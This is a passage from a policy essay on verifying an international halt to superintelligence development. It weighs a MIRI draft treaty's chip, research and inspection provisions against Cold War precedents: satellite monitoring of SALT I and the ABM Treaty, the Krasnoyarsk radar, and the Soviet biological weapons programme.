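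The draft's most unusual provisions restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today (3^4.2 ≈ 100). In the notation used earlier for Brown's double bind, algorithmic progress keeps shrinking *s*, the smallest violation that would change the balance. The research restrictions are meant to hold *s* steady while chip tracking lowers *d*, the smallest violation that monitors would reliably detect in time.

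Article X gives intelligence a formal place in the scheme. It has each party use its national technical means and forbids interference with the other parties' means or deliberate concealment from them. Scher and colleagues borrow from the wording of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but they define the term broadly enough to include cyber collection. They write in their commentary that such means "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations" where superintelligence is concerned. They add interviews with researchers, auditors inside former AI companies, asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours.

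The challenge inspections have a serious weakness because each one needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either country could veto an inspection of itself, though a veto would look suspicious. The draft also lets a state with credible evidence act without the council's prior approval, by sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. But in the most worrying case, where a great power hides a project and refuses entry, the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence and threats, which is much the same as what defenders of partial verification would rely on.

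### MIRI's answer to the charge that China would cheat

A Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog post responds to the objection that China always breaks its word and would start a covert project. The author argues that monitors could track nearly all new production of advanced AI chips because a handful of companies control the critical steps in making them. Existing chips are harder to find. He guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would remain unmonitored, and he expects that number to fall as chips wear out.

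He is less confident about research. The team has no working definition of the research it would restrict and hasn't settled on a way to verify the restriction. He cites early evidence that developers tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, so chip controls alone might block only a third of algorithmic progress. The draft partly addresses this with a list of approved training methods. Inspectors would check the code of every run above 10²² FLOP and treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of forbidden research. A covert project could still test its ideas on unmonitored chips.

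He also suggests monitoring researchers. He guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, and keeping track of 500 people doesn't look very hard. This assumes that humans still do the research. He acknowledges that AI systems capable of doing it would make verification more difficult, and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter wrote that their companies could be close to automating this research.

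The final part of his answer is enforcement. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everybody would spend billions on better verification, accept intrusive inspections, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that couldn't prove its compliance. He calls this "verification at gunpoint".

Much of this answer depends on changing what China wants. If both governments think superintelligence would destroy its builder, neither gains by cheating, and the deterrence condition holds even with poor monitoring. If one of them thinks it could control the result, the gain from cheating might be larger than any penalty short of war. Dodge and Hochberg assume the second case, since they say several regimes regard cutting-edge AI as an essential strategic good. The MIRI team admits that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. The shared fear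 would have to come first, and inspections could then reassure governments that already had a reason to comply.

MIRI's premises don't rule out a weaker deal either. If an unrestrained race probably ends in extinction, then an agreement that delays a covert project for some years is worth having. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and they outline a path that starts with notifications and voluntary disclosure. They need the strict version because they want a halt that could last for decades, and a hidden project would have that long to succeed.

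### The facts in dispute

Most of these writers accept some of the premises behind partial verification. MIRI's team expects some chips to escape, and McGuire relies on the fear of detection. But Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States lead a race than make any deal, so better monitoring would probably not change their minds. For the others, much depends on five factual questions.

One question is how well monitoring and compliance worked in the past. Dodge and Hochberg call the Soviet and Russian record "extremely poor" and cite a 2025 State Department report for examples of Russian violations. But whether partial verification failed also depends on whether the United States noticed each violation in time and whether the violation mattered militarily. The evidence about China is thinner. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on its conduct under trade agreements, while McGuire says it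 has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments but gives no example.

People also disagree about what outsiders can see. Dodge and Hochberg think that the visibility arms control needs is impossible with AI. Scher and colleagues think it depends on the size of the cluster, and they estimate how useful various sources would be to foreign verifiers:

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring | Supply-chain records | Whistleblowers |
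|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | no use listed | very useful | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | no use listed | no use listed | very useful | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | no use listed | no use listed | very useful | very useful |

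These are the team's judgments, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide. If they are roughly right, satellites would become unreliable at some cluster size between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, while a cluster of 1,000 could still break the proposed ban in under two weeks.

The amount of hidden capacity is even less certain. The estimates in MIRI's blog post range from 10,000 to 500,000 chips. At the rates in the table, even 10,000 chips in one place would pass the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. Passing it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the team set the limit well below the level it considers dangerous, but the project could keep running for years. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. Those chips would matter a great deal if McGuire is right that China's own production this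 year will equal only about 2 percent of the AI computing power of American firms.

A strict halt makes it difficult to measure what a cheat would gain, because finding out would mean doing the forbidden research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post discusses a supervised "shadow" project, which would get only as many chips as a covert project might have and test how much it could achieve with them. The author is unsure whether this would be a sensible security test or would lead the compliant side into danger in pursuit of a threat that may not exist. Dodge and Hochberg describe a similar problem in earlier arms control, saying that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons while a cheat went on learning. If so, a government that signs a deal gives up some information, even if all its satellites keep working.

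The remaining question is how much access states would grant. Dodge and Hochberg think proprietary models make effective verification impossible. MIRI's team thinks sufficiently frightened governments would let inspectors in, despite the risk of espionage. But even the MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres, and compensates with automated monitoring. A government that wanted to hide a project could well choose such a site.

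## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty were checked without inspectors

The main Cold War precedent for partial verification is a pair of agreements that President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One limited long-range nuclear missiles, and the other limited anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are built to shoot them down. Both came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which began in November 1969. Neither agreement gave either side the right to send inspectors.

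### The terms

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) covered long-range missiles, ran for five years and was mostly a freeze. In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties promised not to start building any more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Most of these launchers were silos, reinforced shafts in the ground. Each side could finish the silos it had already begun and put newer missiles in old ones, but it couldn't convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. A protocol capped missile submarines and their launch tubes.

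| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers (frozen) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes (ceiling) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (ceiling) | 44 | 62 |

The United States could go above 656 submarine missile tubes, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an equal number of older launchers.

The ICBM totals in the table come from the official history by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, because the agreement contains no such numbers. It froze whatever existed, so each government needed its own count of the other's silos before it could check anything. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a secret talk to officials before the signing, CIA director Richard Helms described what happened when the chief American negotiator set out some details about Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet delegates, only a few of whom had been told about their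 own country's forces, raised their eyebrows and took notes.

The ABM Treaty had no end date and was much more detailed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, each side could defend two areas, its capital and one ICBM field, with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't together form a regional defence. The idea was to leave each country open to retaliation, which would reduce the pressure on the other to build more missiles. A later protocol cut the limit to one area per side.

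The treaty also restricted radars, since an interceptor needs one to find its target. Each party could have up to six radar complexes around its capital, each no more than three kilometres across, and up to two large radars and eighteen smaller ones at its ICBM field. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be little use for defending the interior. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space, and giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles.

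### What the satellites photographed

American negotiators had demanded on-site inspection since 1946, and Soviet negotiators had usually called it an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, shows that the United States had stopped needing on-site inspection before the Soviet Union finally refused it. Some American officials concluded as early as 1965 that they could check limits on launchers from outside the Soviet Union. By July 1968 the American government was privately willing to do without on-site inspection, though it kept asking for it until 1970, when the Soviet Union ruled it out.

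Photographic satellites had changed American minds. *Arms control and satellites*, a Space Review history based on declassified files, describes three generations of them. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed huge areas and then dropped its film to Earth in a capsule. Transporting and processing the film could take several more days. Analysts could find buildings, submarines and aircraft in the pictures but learn few technical details about them. From 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, took close-ups of a few places that CORONA had located. HEXAGON, which first flew in June 1971, was designed to combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail.

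The American SALT proposals assumed that photographs would be available from HEXAGON, a satellite that had not yet been built. The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, but Nixon reversed the decision after a CIA official wrote a series of papers pointing out that the proposals depended on it.

Coverage was far from continuous. Planners expected about four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year, and a HEXAGON satellite sent back roughly one capsule of film a week while in orbit. In the most demanding case they considered, monitoring SALT would take six missions of each type, at an extra cost of $144 million. The additional flights would photograph built-up areas twice every six months, to look for mobile ABM launchers, and naval sites every two months. Even then, weeks could pass between pictures of the same place. That was good enough for monitoring silos, which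 take many months to build and cannot move, but a mobile launcher could be driven away between pictures.

Clouds, darkness and equipment failures also interfered with satellite surveillance. Perry noted that few public assessments gave much weight to these ordinary obstacles, or to the chance that a revealing activity would begin and end between two satellite passes. In May 1972 American officials were already working out which satellite to launch early if the next HEXAGON mission failed.

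### What radars and radio interception added

Missile flight tests gave outsiders information they couldn't get from missiles in silos. During a test, the missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American ground stations around the Soviet Union listened to these signals, as did ships and aircraft under the flight path. RHYOLITE, a satellite designed for the same job, first flew in June 1970. Radars outside Soviet territory could also track a test missile through part of its flight, which helped analysts work out its path and count the objects it released.

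Other satellites picked up the emissions of Soviet radars. In November 1970 a contractor for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran American spy satellites, said that photographs would be the first to show new ABM launch sites, but that intercepted signals would be more useful for detecting a better radar or a change in how an old one was operated.

All these methods depended on the other side testing or transmitting something. In August 1972, Major General Lew Allen, a senior NRO officer, worried that the Soviet Union might disguise an ABM as an anti-aircraft missile. Its developers could leave telemetry out of the tests, and nobody could object, because routine anti-aircraft tests often had none. Photographs probably would not show which kind of missile it was either. Allen added that the Soviet Union was getting better at avoiding satellite detection and had restricted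 the emissions of one air-defence radar.

Helms ranked the possible limits by how well the CIA could check them. It could count silos, launch pads and aircraft. It could discover that the Soviet Union was deploying mobile ICBMs, but this might take a year or so, and it could only roughly estimate how many there were. Its estimates of a warhead's explosive power and accuracy were reasonable but imprecise. Nobody had found a way to tell "from 100 miles up" how many warheads were inside a missile's nose.

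The satellite operators were less confident than the negotiators. According to The Space Review, one NRO officer wrote that the agency's representative needed to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do, and another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO. These memos qualify Helms's account, but they cover all the limits under discussion, including some that were left out of the agreements. The files contain little sign that anyone doubted the satellites could do the central task of counting fixed launchers.

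### The rules that protected monitoring

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement are almost identical. Each has three parts:

1. Each party uses its own "national technical means of verification", in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
2. Neither party interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
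3. Neither party uses deliberate concealment that impedes verification, though nobody has to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

The second and third rules made it a violation in itself to blind a satellite or build a roof over a silo to hide a launcher, whatever the launcher contained. Without those rules, a country could have done either and called it a matter of national security. Leaving a data centre off a declaration would likewise be a violation in itself in an AI agreement.

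The wording was vague because both governments wanted to avoid talking about spy satellites. Helms said that the Soviet Union would not openly agree to anything that seemed to infringe its sovereignty, although it had launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States the previous year. The United States also wanted to keep its satellites secret. In 1969 the head of NASA suggested building an open satellite just for arms control, so that nobody would need to reveal the secret ones, but the administration didn't take up the idea.

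Vague wording left gaps in both agreements. Neither defined national technical means, and the Soviet Union informally distinguished them from "espionage", such as flights by the U-2 spy plane. In *Breakout*, a draft that Rand prepared for the US arms control agency in the 1970s, Harris pointed out that the articles protected satellites only while they were checking the terms of the agreements. A country had virtually no legal duty to stop hiding the accuracy of its missiles, for example, since neither agreement limited accuracy. The exemption for current practices also let each side continue whatever concealment it was already using. This worried the American delegation, which made a formal statement stressing that Article V applied to the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed, but the Soviet delegation made no matching statement.

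The non-interference rule lasted much longer than the freeze. Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, lists later agreements that repeated it, including the 1987 INF Treaty and the 2010 New START treaty. The rule was relatively easy to keep because each side had its own satellites to protect.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Satellite photographs could not always settle questions about compliance, so Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met to discuss doubtful cases. The two governments set it up on 21 December 1972, and it also handled questions about the Interim Agreement. Either party could ask about a suspicious building or about possibly unintentional interference with its satellites, and the other could supply information voluntarily. The commission also agreed on procedures for dismantling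 old launchers so that satellite photographs would show they were out of use.

The Standing Consultative Commission had no inspectors and could not rule that anyone had broken the agreement. Each government judged the other's answers for itself, and a dissatisfied government could take the matter to its leaders or withdraw on six months' notice.

Raising a complaint could also expose intelligence methods. Perry observed that the United States had to reveal what it knew about a violation to get the violation stopped. Telling Soviet officials about a hidden radar might show them how the Americans had found it and help them hide the next one better. A confidential commission reduced this problem because the American side didn't have to publish its evidence.

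### Fitting the limits to the sensors

The Americans chose what to limit partly based on what they could monitor. The Verification Panel, an interagency committee under Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, considered each type of weapon separately and began by working out which limits the United States could check on its own. Richard Helms, the CIA director, said Washington was determined not to accept any limit it couldn't monitor unilaterally with real confidence. He also wanted the terms to be precise, because the president would hold the CIA responsible for monitoring them.

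This is why the agreement counted launchers rather than missiles. A missile can sit in a factory or a shed, while a silo is a large construction site in a known place. Submarines are harder to follow at sea, but they first spend a long time in shipyards, where cameras can find them. The Congressional Research Service explained in 1982 that if an agreement cut missiles but left the launchers standing, a country could secretly put extra missiles into the empty silos. Capping the number of silos limits how many missiles can be ready to fire, even if nobody knows how many exist.

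The negotiators looked for visible substitutes for things they wanted to control but couldn't observe. They couldn't measure the power of a missile in its silo, so the two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos by more than 10–15 percent. The substitute was imperfect because, as Perry noted, a missile's size indicates little about its accuracy or the number of its warheads. The two sides also never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

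The ABM Treaty's rules covered things that monitors could observe at several stages of an ABM programme, as substitutes for intent. A satellite can show where a radar stands and which way it faces, though not what an engineer intends to do with it. Tests of an anti-aircraft missile against an incoming warhead would suggest a forbidden purpose before anyone deployed the missile.

Harris warned that this approach would tempt negotiators to place limits on things they could verify, even when other things mattered more to the strategic balance. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake by capping the number of large data centres, which are easy to photograph, without limiting research methods.

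### Why so much went unlimited

The 1972 agreements left some things out because satellites couldn't see them. People often give this reason for the omission of warheads and multiple warheads, but it is misleading for some of the omissions.

SALT I did not limit missile stockpiles, apparently mostly because such a limit would have been hard to verify. Counting spare missiles would have required access to factories and storage buildings, which the Soviet Union refused. Leaving them out was also fairly tolerable because a missile without a launcher is much less dangerous than one that is ready to fire.

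Problems with verification also helped prevent limits on the power and accuracy of warheads, as did both sides' military plans. Helms said a ban on all flight tests might have frozen these qualities at their current level. The Soviet Union thought it was behind in several of these areas and wasn't prepared to stop testing.

The Interim Agreement left out mobile ICBMs even though the CIA thought that the United States could verify a complete ban on them. The CIA thought that a numerical limit would leave a lot of uncertainty. The American delegation proposed a ban but withdrew it on 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, "in the interest of concluding the Interim Agreement". It warned that it would regard any deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement didn't limit long-range bombers either, although Helms said that the CIA could count aircraft.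 This was at least partly because each side wanted a definition that would include the other's bombers and exclude its own.

The most important omission was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target, so a country could multiply its warheads while obeying a freeze on launchers. Once MIRVs were deployed, outside monitoring was almost no help. Perry called the ability of national technical means to distinguish a missile with MIRVs from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent".

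But a government could have tried to stop MIRVs earlier, during testing. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon argues that the United States could have monitored a ban on further flight tests without inspectors, and that an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration this. He calls verification concerns "hardly decisive".

The NRO's files make the test ban look harder than Krepon suggests. American spy satellites also released several objects, their film capsules, that fell back to Earth. In October 1969 Allen, then a colonel, reported that no observable feature of a capsule, such as its weight or release time, distinguished it from a warhead clearly enough to write a verifiable ban. Another officer feared that a ban would bind only the United States, because Congress wouldn't pay for secret tests. However, some of the drafting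 problem came from the NRO's wish to protect its own satellites, and neither memo shows that a serious Soviet test programme would have escaped notice.

*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper from the month of the signing, reports that the United States proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs. The Soviet Union proposed limits on producing and deploying them but refused the inspections that a production limit would need. The paper presents this as a dispute about verification, but each proposal also favoured the side that made it. The United States was ahead in testing, so a test ban would have preserved its lead, while a production ban would have let the Soviet Union keep testing until it caught up. The paper also acknowledges that MIRV was the only offensive programme the United States had under way at the time.

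Those who made the decision later gave mainly military and political reasons. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, wrote that MIRVs were a fairly cheap way to answer the Soviet build-up when many members of Congress opposed military spending. Kissinger called them a counterweight to growing Soviet numbers. His aide William Hyland thought that a ban would have provoked a "bloody fight" in Washington, and doubted that Nixon could have persuaded the Pentagon to accept both a ban and sharp limits on ABMs. According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, a historian's working paper, opponents of a ban in the White House and the Pentagon prevailed over its supporters in the State Department, but misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs.

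Military preference explains the MIRV omission better than verification does, but the time for agreeing on a verifiable ban was limited. A ban might have been checkable while MIRVs were still being tested, but after that monitors had to look for indirect signs. Weiss (1973) recorded in *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* that by September 1973 the CIA expected the new Soviet missiles with MIRVs to require visible changes to their silos, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency was less sure. A limit on AI training methods could face a similar deadline, since a method that developers have already tested may leave no outward sign when they use it.

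### What made 1972 favourable

The two forces were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more launchers, but according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense history, American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy offset this. Neither side was so far ahead that the other saw a freeze as surrender, and neither was close enough to winning to have a strong reason to cheat.

Both arsenals were also very large. Sixteen secret silos would have added about 1 percent to the Soviet total of 1,618. The satellites therefore only had to find a programme big enough to change the balance, and they had time to do so. Helms thought that the Soviet Union would see little point in risking the whole agreement for small violations, and that the United States would detect large ones.

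Mobile missiles show how large this margin was. Krepon puts Soviet missile production during the talks at 200 to 300 a year. If the Soviet Union had secretly made all of them mobile and the CIA had taken a year to notice, the Soviet force could have grown by 12 to 19 percent in that time. Even in this deliberately extreme case, the United States could still have retaliated with its own ICBMs and its submarines at sea.

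By 1972, analysts had almost twelve years of satellite photographs, covering most of the period when the Soviet Union built its silos. In 1968 they had felt able to report that no new ICBM complex had appeared anywhere in the country over the previous year. They knew what an ordinary Soviet missile site looked like, so an unusual one stood out. A government that starts monitoring only after it signs an agreement lacks this record for comparison.

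The United States, too, gave up little by accepting the limits. According to the briefing paper, it had no intention of building more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile wasn't due until the 1980s. This made the agreement easier to accept with imperfect checks, because a Soviet violation would not have left the United States much worse off than having no agreement.

Perry identified three assumptions behind American confidence: that national technical means could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, that the Soviet Union couldn't hide an expansion long enough to threaten the balance, and that Soviet leaders wouldn't seriously try to cheat as long as they believed the first two. Helms made a similar point about spies. They were too unreliable for anyone to promise the president results, but Soviet leaders could never rule out their presence.

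Finally, the weapons were familiar and changed slowly enough for officials to describe what they were looking for. Helms did not expect that to last. Asked to imagine an ABM system based on lasers, he said he couldn't promise to monitor a ban on one "until you can tell me what it looks like." He doubted that a treaty on strategic weapons could survive many years unless the parties kept extending it to cover new kinds.

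## What outside monitoring caught and missed

In July 1979 the State Department published a list of the disputes that had arisen under the 1972 agreements, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes the full text. The United States had raised eight questions about Soviet conduct, and the Soviet Union had raised six about American conduct. The Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II that year, so it had a motive to present the record kindly. But the list is specific about what American intelligence saw and when. Six of the American questions went like this:

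| What American intelligence noticed | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silos of a new design at Soviet missile fields | 1973 | Soviet officials said they were launch-control posts; the United States came to agree and closed the matter in early 1977 |
| An air-defence radar apparently tracking missiles during tests, which might have been ABM work | 1973–74 | Soviet officials denied it, and the activity soon stopped |
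| More concealment around missile programmes | 1974 | The United States complained, and by early 1975 the practice no longer seemed to be growing |
| A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | October 1975 | The two sides agreed that Kamchatka counted as a test range |
| 41 old launchers still not dismantled after the deadline | Early 1976 | Soviet officials admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, and finished the work |
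| A large net over a silo at a test range | Early 1977 | Soviet officials said the rules didn't apply, then removed the net |

None of these seems to have changed the military balance. The 41 overdue launchers were about 2.5 percent of the Soviet ICBM total. But the silos show a limit of satellite monitoring. Satellites detected the digging soon enough, but a shaft for a launch crew looks much like a shaft for a missile, and the United States needed more intelligence and years of talks to determine what the shafts were for.

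Concealment was hard to judge because people also cover things for ordinary reasons. From 1973, American crews put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out while they worked. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters also blocked its satellites' view. The United States denied hiding anything, cut the size of the shelters by almost half, and stopped using them in May 1979.

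The State Department maintained that Soviet concealment had never prevented it from verifying either agreement. Critics were more worried. A paper in the CIA's declassified files, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, describes a "massive" Soviet camouflage effort since 1972, and the Senate Intelligence Committee expected Moscow to continue nearly all its concealment under SALT II. Both accounts could be right, since a state can hide a great deal without hiding what an agreement limits.

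Some suspicions were wrong. American newspapers reported that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, but government analysts had examined the incidents in 1975 and traced them to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

### The SS-19

The dispute over the SS-19 missile was more serious, although the State Department did not call the missile a violation. It was about the meaning of "heavy", a word the Interim Agreement used in its ban on converting silos but did not define. The Americans defined a heavy missile as one "significantly" larger in volume than the largest existing light missile. According to a 1975 White House record in the Ford Library, they never explained what "significantly" meant, and the Soviet side rejected the definition. Defense Secretary Laird nevertheless told Senator Henry Jackson in writing that the Soviet Union could enlarge its light missiles by only about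 30 percent, a figure that wasn't part of the agreement.

The Soviet Union then began deploying the SS-19, which was large enough for the United States to raise the matter in early 1975. The two governments eventually drew a clear line in SALT II, based on a missile's launch weight and payload. The SS-19 also carried several warheads, so it probably added more to Soviet strength than anything in the table.

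American intelligence saw the new missile and had a good idea of its size. A better satellite would not have helped, because the two governments had never agreed on a size limit. An AI agreement that restricted "large" training runs without an agreed way to measure them could fail in the same way.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union plainly broke the ABM Treaty's rule that new early-warning radars must stand at the edge of the country and face outward. Around 1979 it began building a huge one in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across about 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

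An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after it had been under construction for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, written before arms talks opened in Geneva in 1985, reported that American officials expected it to start operating in 1987, so they had about four years' warning. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said that American security had "not yet suffered" from any Soviet violation. The radar could not shoot anything down. To exploit it, the Soviet Union would also have had to deploy interceptors across much of the country, which would have taken more time and given satellites more to detect.

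The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that this was how the treaty was meant to work, because it made cheating visible long before the cheating mattered militarily. That seems right, but the case weakens the claim that the risk of detection deters cheating, since the Soviet Union built a ten-storey building that nobody could have expected to hide from satellites forever.

Soviet officials may have expected to win the argument over what the radar was for. They said it tracked objects in space, and in 1972 the two sides had agreed to exempt large radars built for that purpose from one of the treaty's limits. Gelb reported in The New York Times (*U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*) that some British and American intelligence experts thought they couldn't rule out this explanation, though most of the Reagan administration disagreed. But in a private note of December 1986,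 which George Washington University has put online, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

The American response was weak. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow but took no countermeasures. Five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1987. It then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported.

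In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. By then the government had decided to take it down. He complained that the station had endangered the treaty and made Washington wary of signing new ones. In the deterrence formula, the penalty that mattered seems to have been the loss of agreements the Soviet Union wanted. That penalty took effect more than six years after the station was discovered, under leaders who had not made the decision to build it.

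### Why it took years to find

Cloud and the long Arctic night, which the Los Angeles Times blamed in its 1985 article, can't be the whole explanation. The site is well south of the Arctic Circle, at about the latitude of northern Scotland, and has long summer days. Cloud can spoil a season of pictures, but it is unlikely to have covered the site every time a satellite passed for four years.

A change in the satellites may have mattered more. HEXAGON, the film satellite that the SALT proposals depended on, could photograph almost the entire Soviet landmass in one mission. In late 1976 the United States launched the first KENNEN, which could deliver a picture in about an hour but photographed only a narrow strip or a single frame at a time. The Space Review's *Above Top Secret* quotes a former reconnaissance official who says that KENNEN replaced HEXAGON because the government couldn't afford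 both, even though KENNEN "couldn't do the HEX mission". KENNEN was excellent for watching a known site, but finding an unknown one required somebody to search for it.

The number of wide-area missions fell sharply. SALT-era planners had expected about four HEXAGON launches a year, but there were only four from 1980 to 1984, and none in 1981. The satellites stayed in orbit longer than the early ones, which made up for some of the difference, but the reconnaissance agency achieved this by returning film less often, so analysts waited longer for the pictures.

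Analysts also had to recognise what they were looking at. A radar in its early stages is a building site with foundations and a road, and the natural place to look for a new early-warning radar was along the border, where the treaty allowed one. The Space Review's article doesn't discuss Krasnoyarsk, so the link between fewer missions and the late discovery is an inference, but it fits the dates better than the weather does. If the inference is right, the delay resulted partly from decisions about budgets and search areas, and a government that relied on satellites to check an AI agreement would have to keep paying for routine searches of places where it expected to find nothing.

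### The biological weapons programme

On 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the missile agreements, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors either. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to start a new one of their own, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

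The programme became by far the largest in the world. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reported that much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation and employed several thousand scientists and technicians. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. His figures are hard to check because the official Soviet documents are still secret.

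Western governments had some clues, including one from an accident. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, and the CIA blamed weapons research. The Kremlin denied it, though Russia's president later admitted it, according to The Spectator (1993). American satellites photographed the Soviet Union throughout, yet Western governments had little idea how big the programme was.

American and British intelligence learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. His account showed that the program was ten times larger than they had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992 and provided more detail. Even these men knew only part of the story because, as Zilinskas points out, Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the highest-level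 decisions.

American intelligence also made the opposite mistake of overestimating a threat. Zilinskas writes that Soviet deception led senior American officials to worry about a supposed Soviet superiority in chemical weapons, although the Soviet military seems to have given those weapons only a minor role. One of these officials was Harold Brown, who had explained "adequate" verification to the Senate.

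The response to the biological programme was slow and quiet. Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States, but President Bush did not raise it with Gorbachev when they met at Malta that December, according to the National Security Archive. After the Soviet Union dissolved, President Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work, and in 1992 he publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying it.

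The programme's effect on the military balance is unclear. Both sides could already destroy each other with nuclear weapons, so large stocks of anthrax may not have changed what either dared to do. But if biological weapons had been decisive, Pasechnik's warning, which came 17 years after the treaty, would have been far too late to meet Brown's standard.

The motives also show why *G*, the gain from cheating, is hard to estimate. According to Zilinskas, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted the programme largely because Soviet biology was far behind the West and he thought only a military purpose would bring in enough money. A foreign analyst weighing the battlefield value of anthrax would have missed the benefit of more funding for biology.

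### Why satellites found one and missed the other

Two properties explain most of the difference: whether the forbidden activity looks different from a permitted one, and whether it needs large fixed structures.

A missile silo is both easy to see and distinctive, because it is a big hole in a known place and few peaceful activities require anything like it. The Krasnoyarsk radar was even bigger, and its position and direction made it suspicious, but observers could not tell from its appearance alone whether it would track missiles or satellites. Biological weapons are neither easy to see nor distinctive to a useful degree. The Soviet programme did use large plants, but they could pass for ordinary industry. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who note that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

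The wording of a rule can make violations easier to recognise, as the ABM Treaty's rules on where radars could be built did. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans work according to its purpose and allows research for defence and medicine, so even a perfect photograph of a laboratory would not show whether a country was complying.

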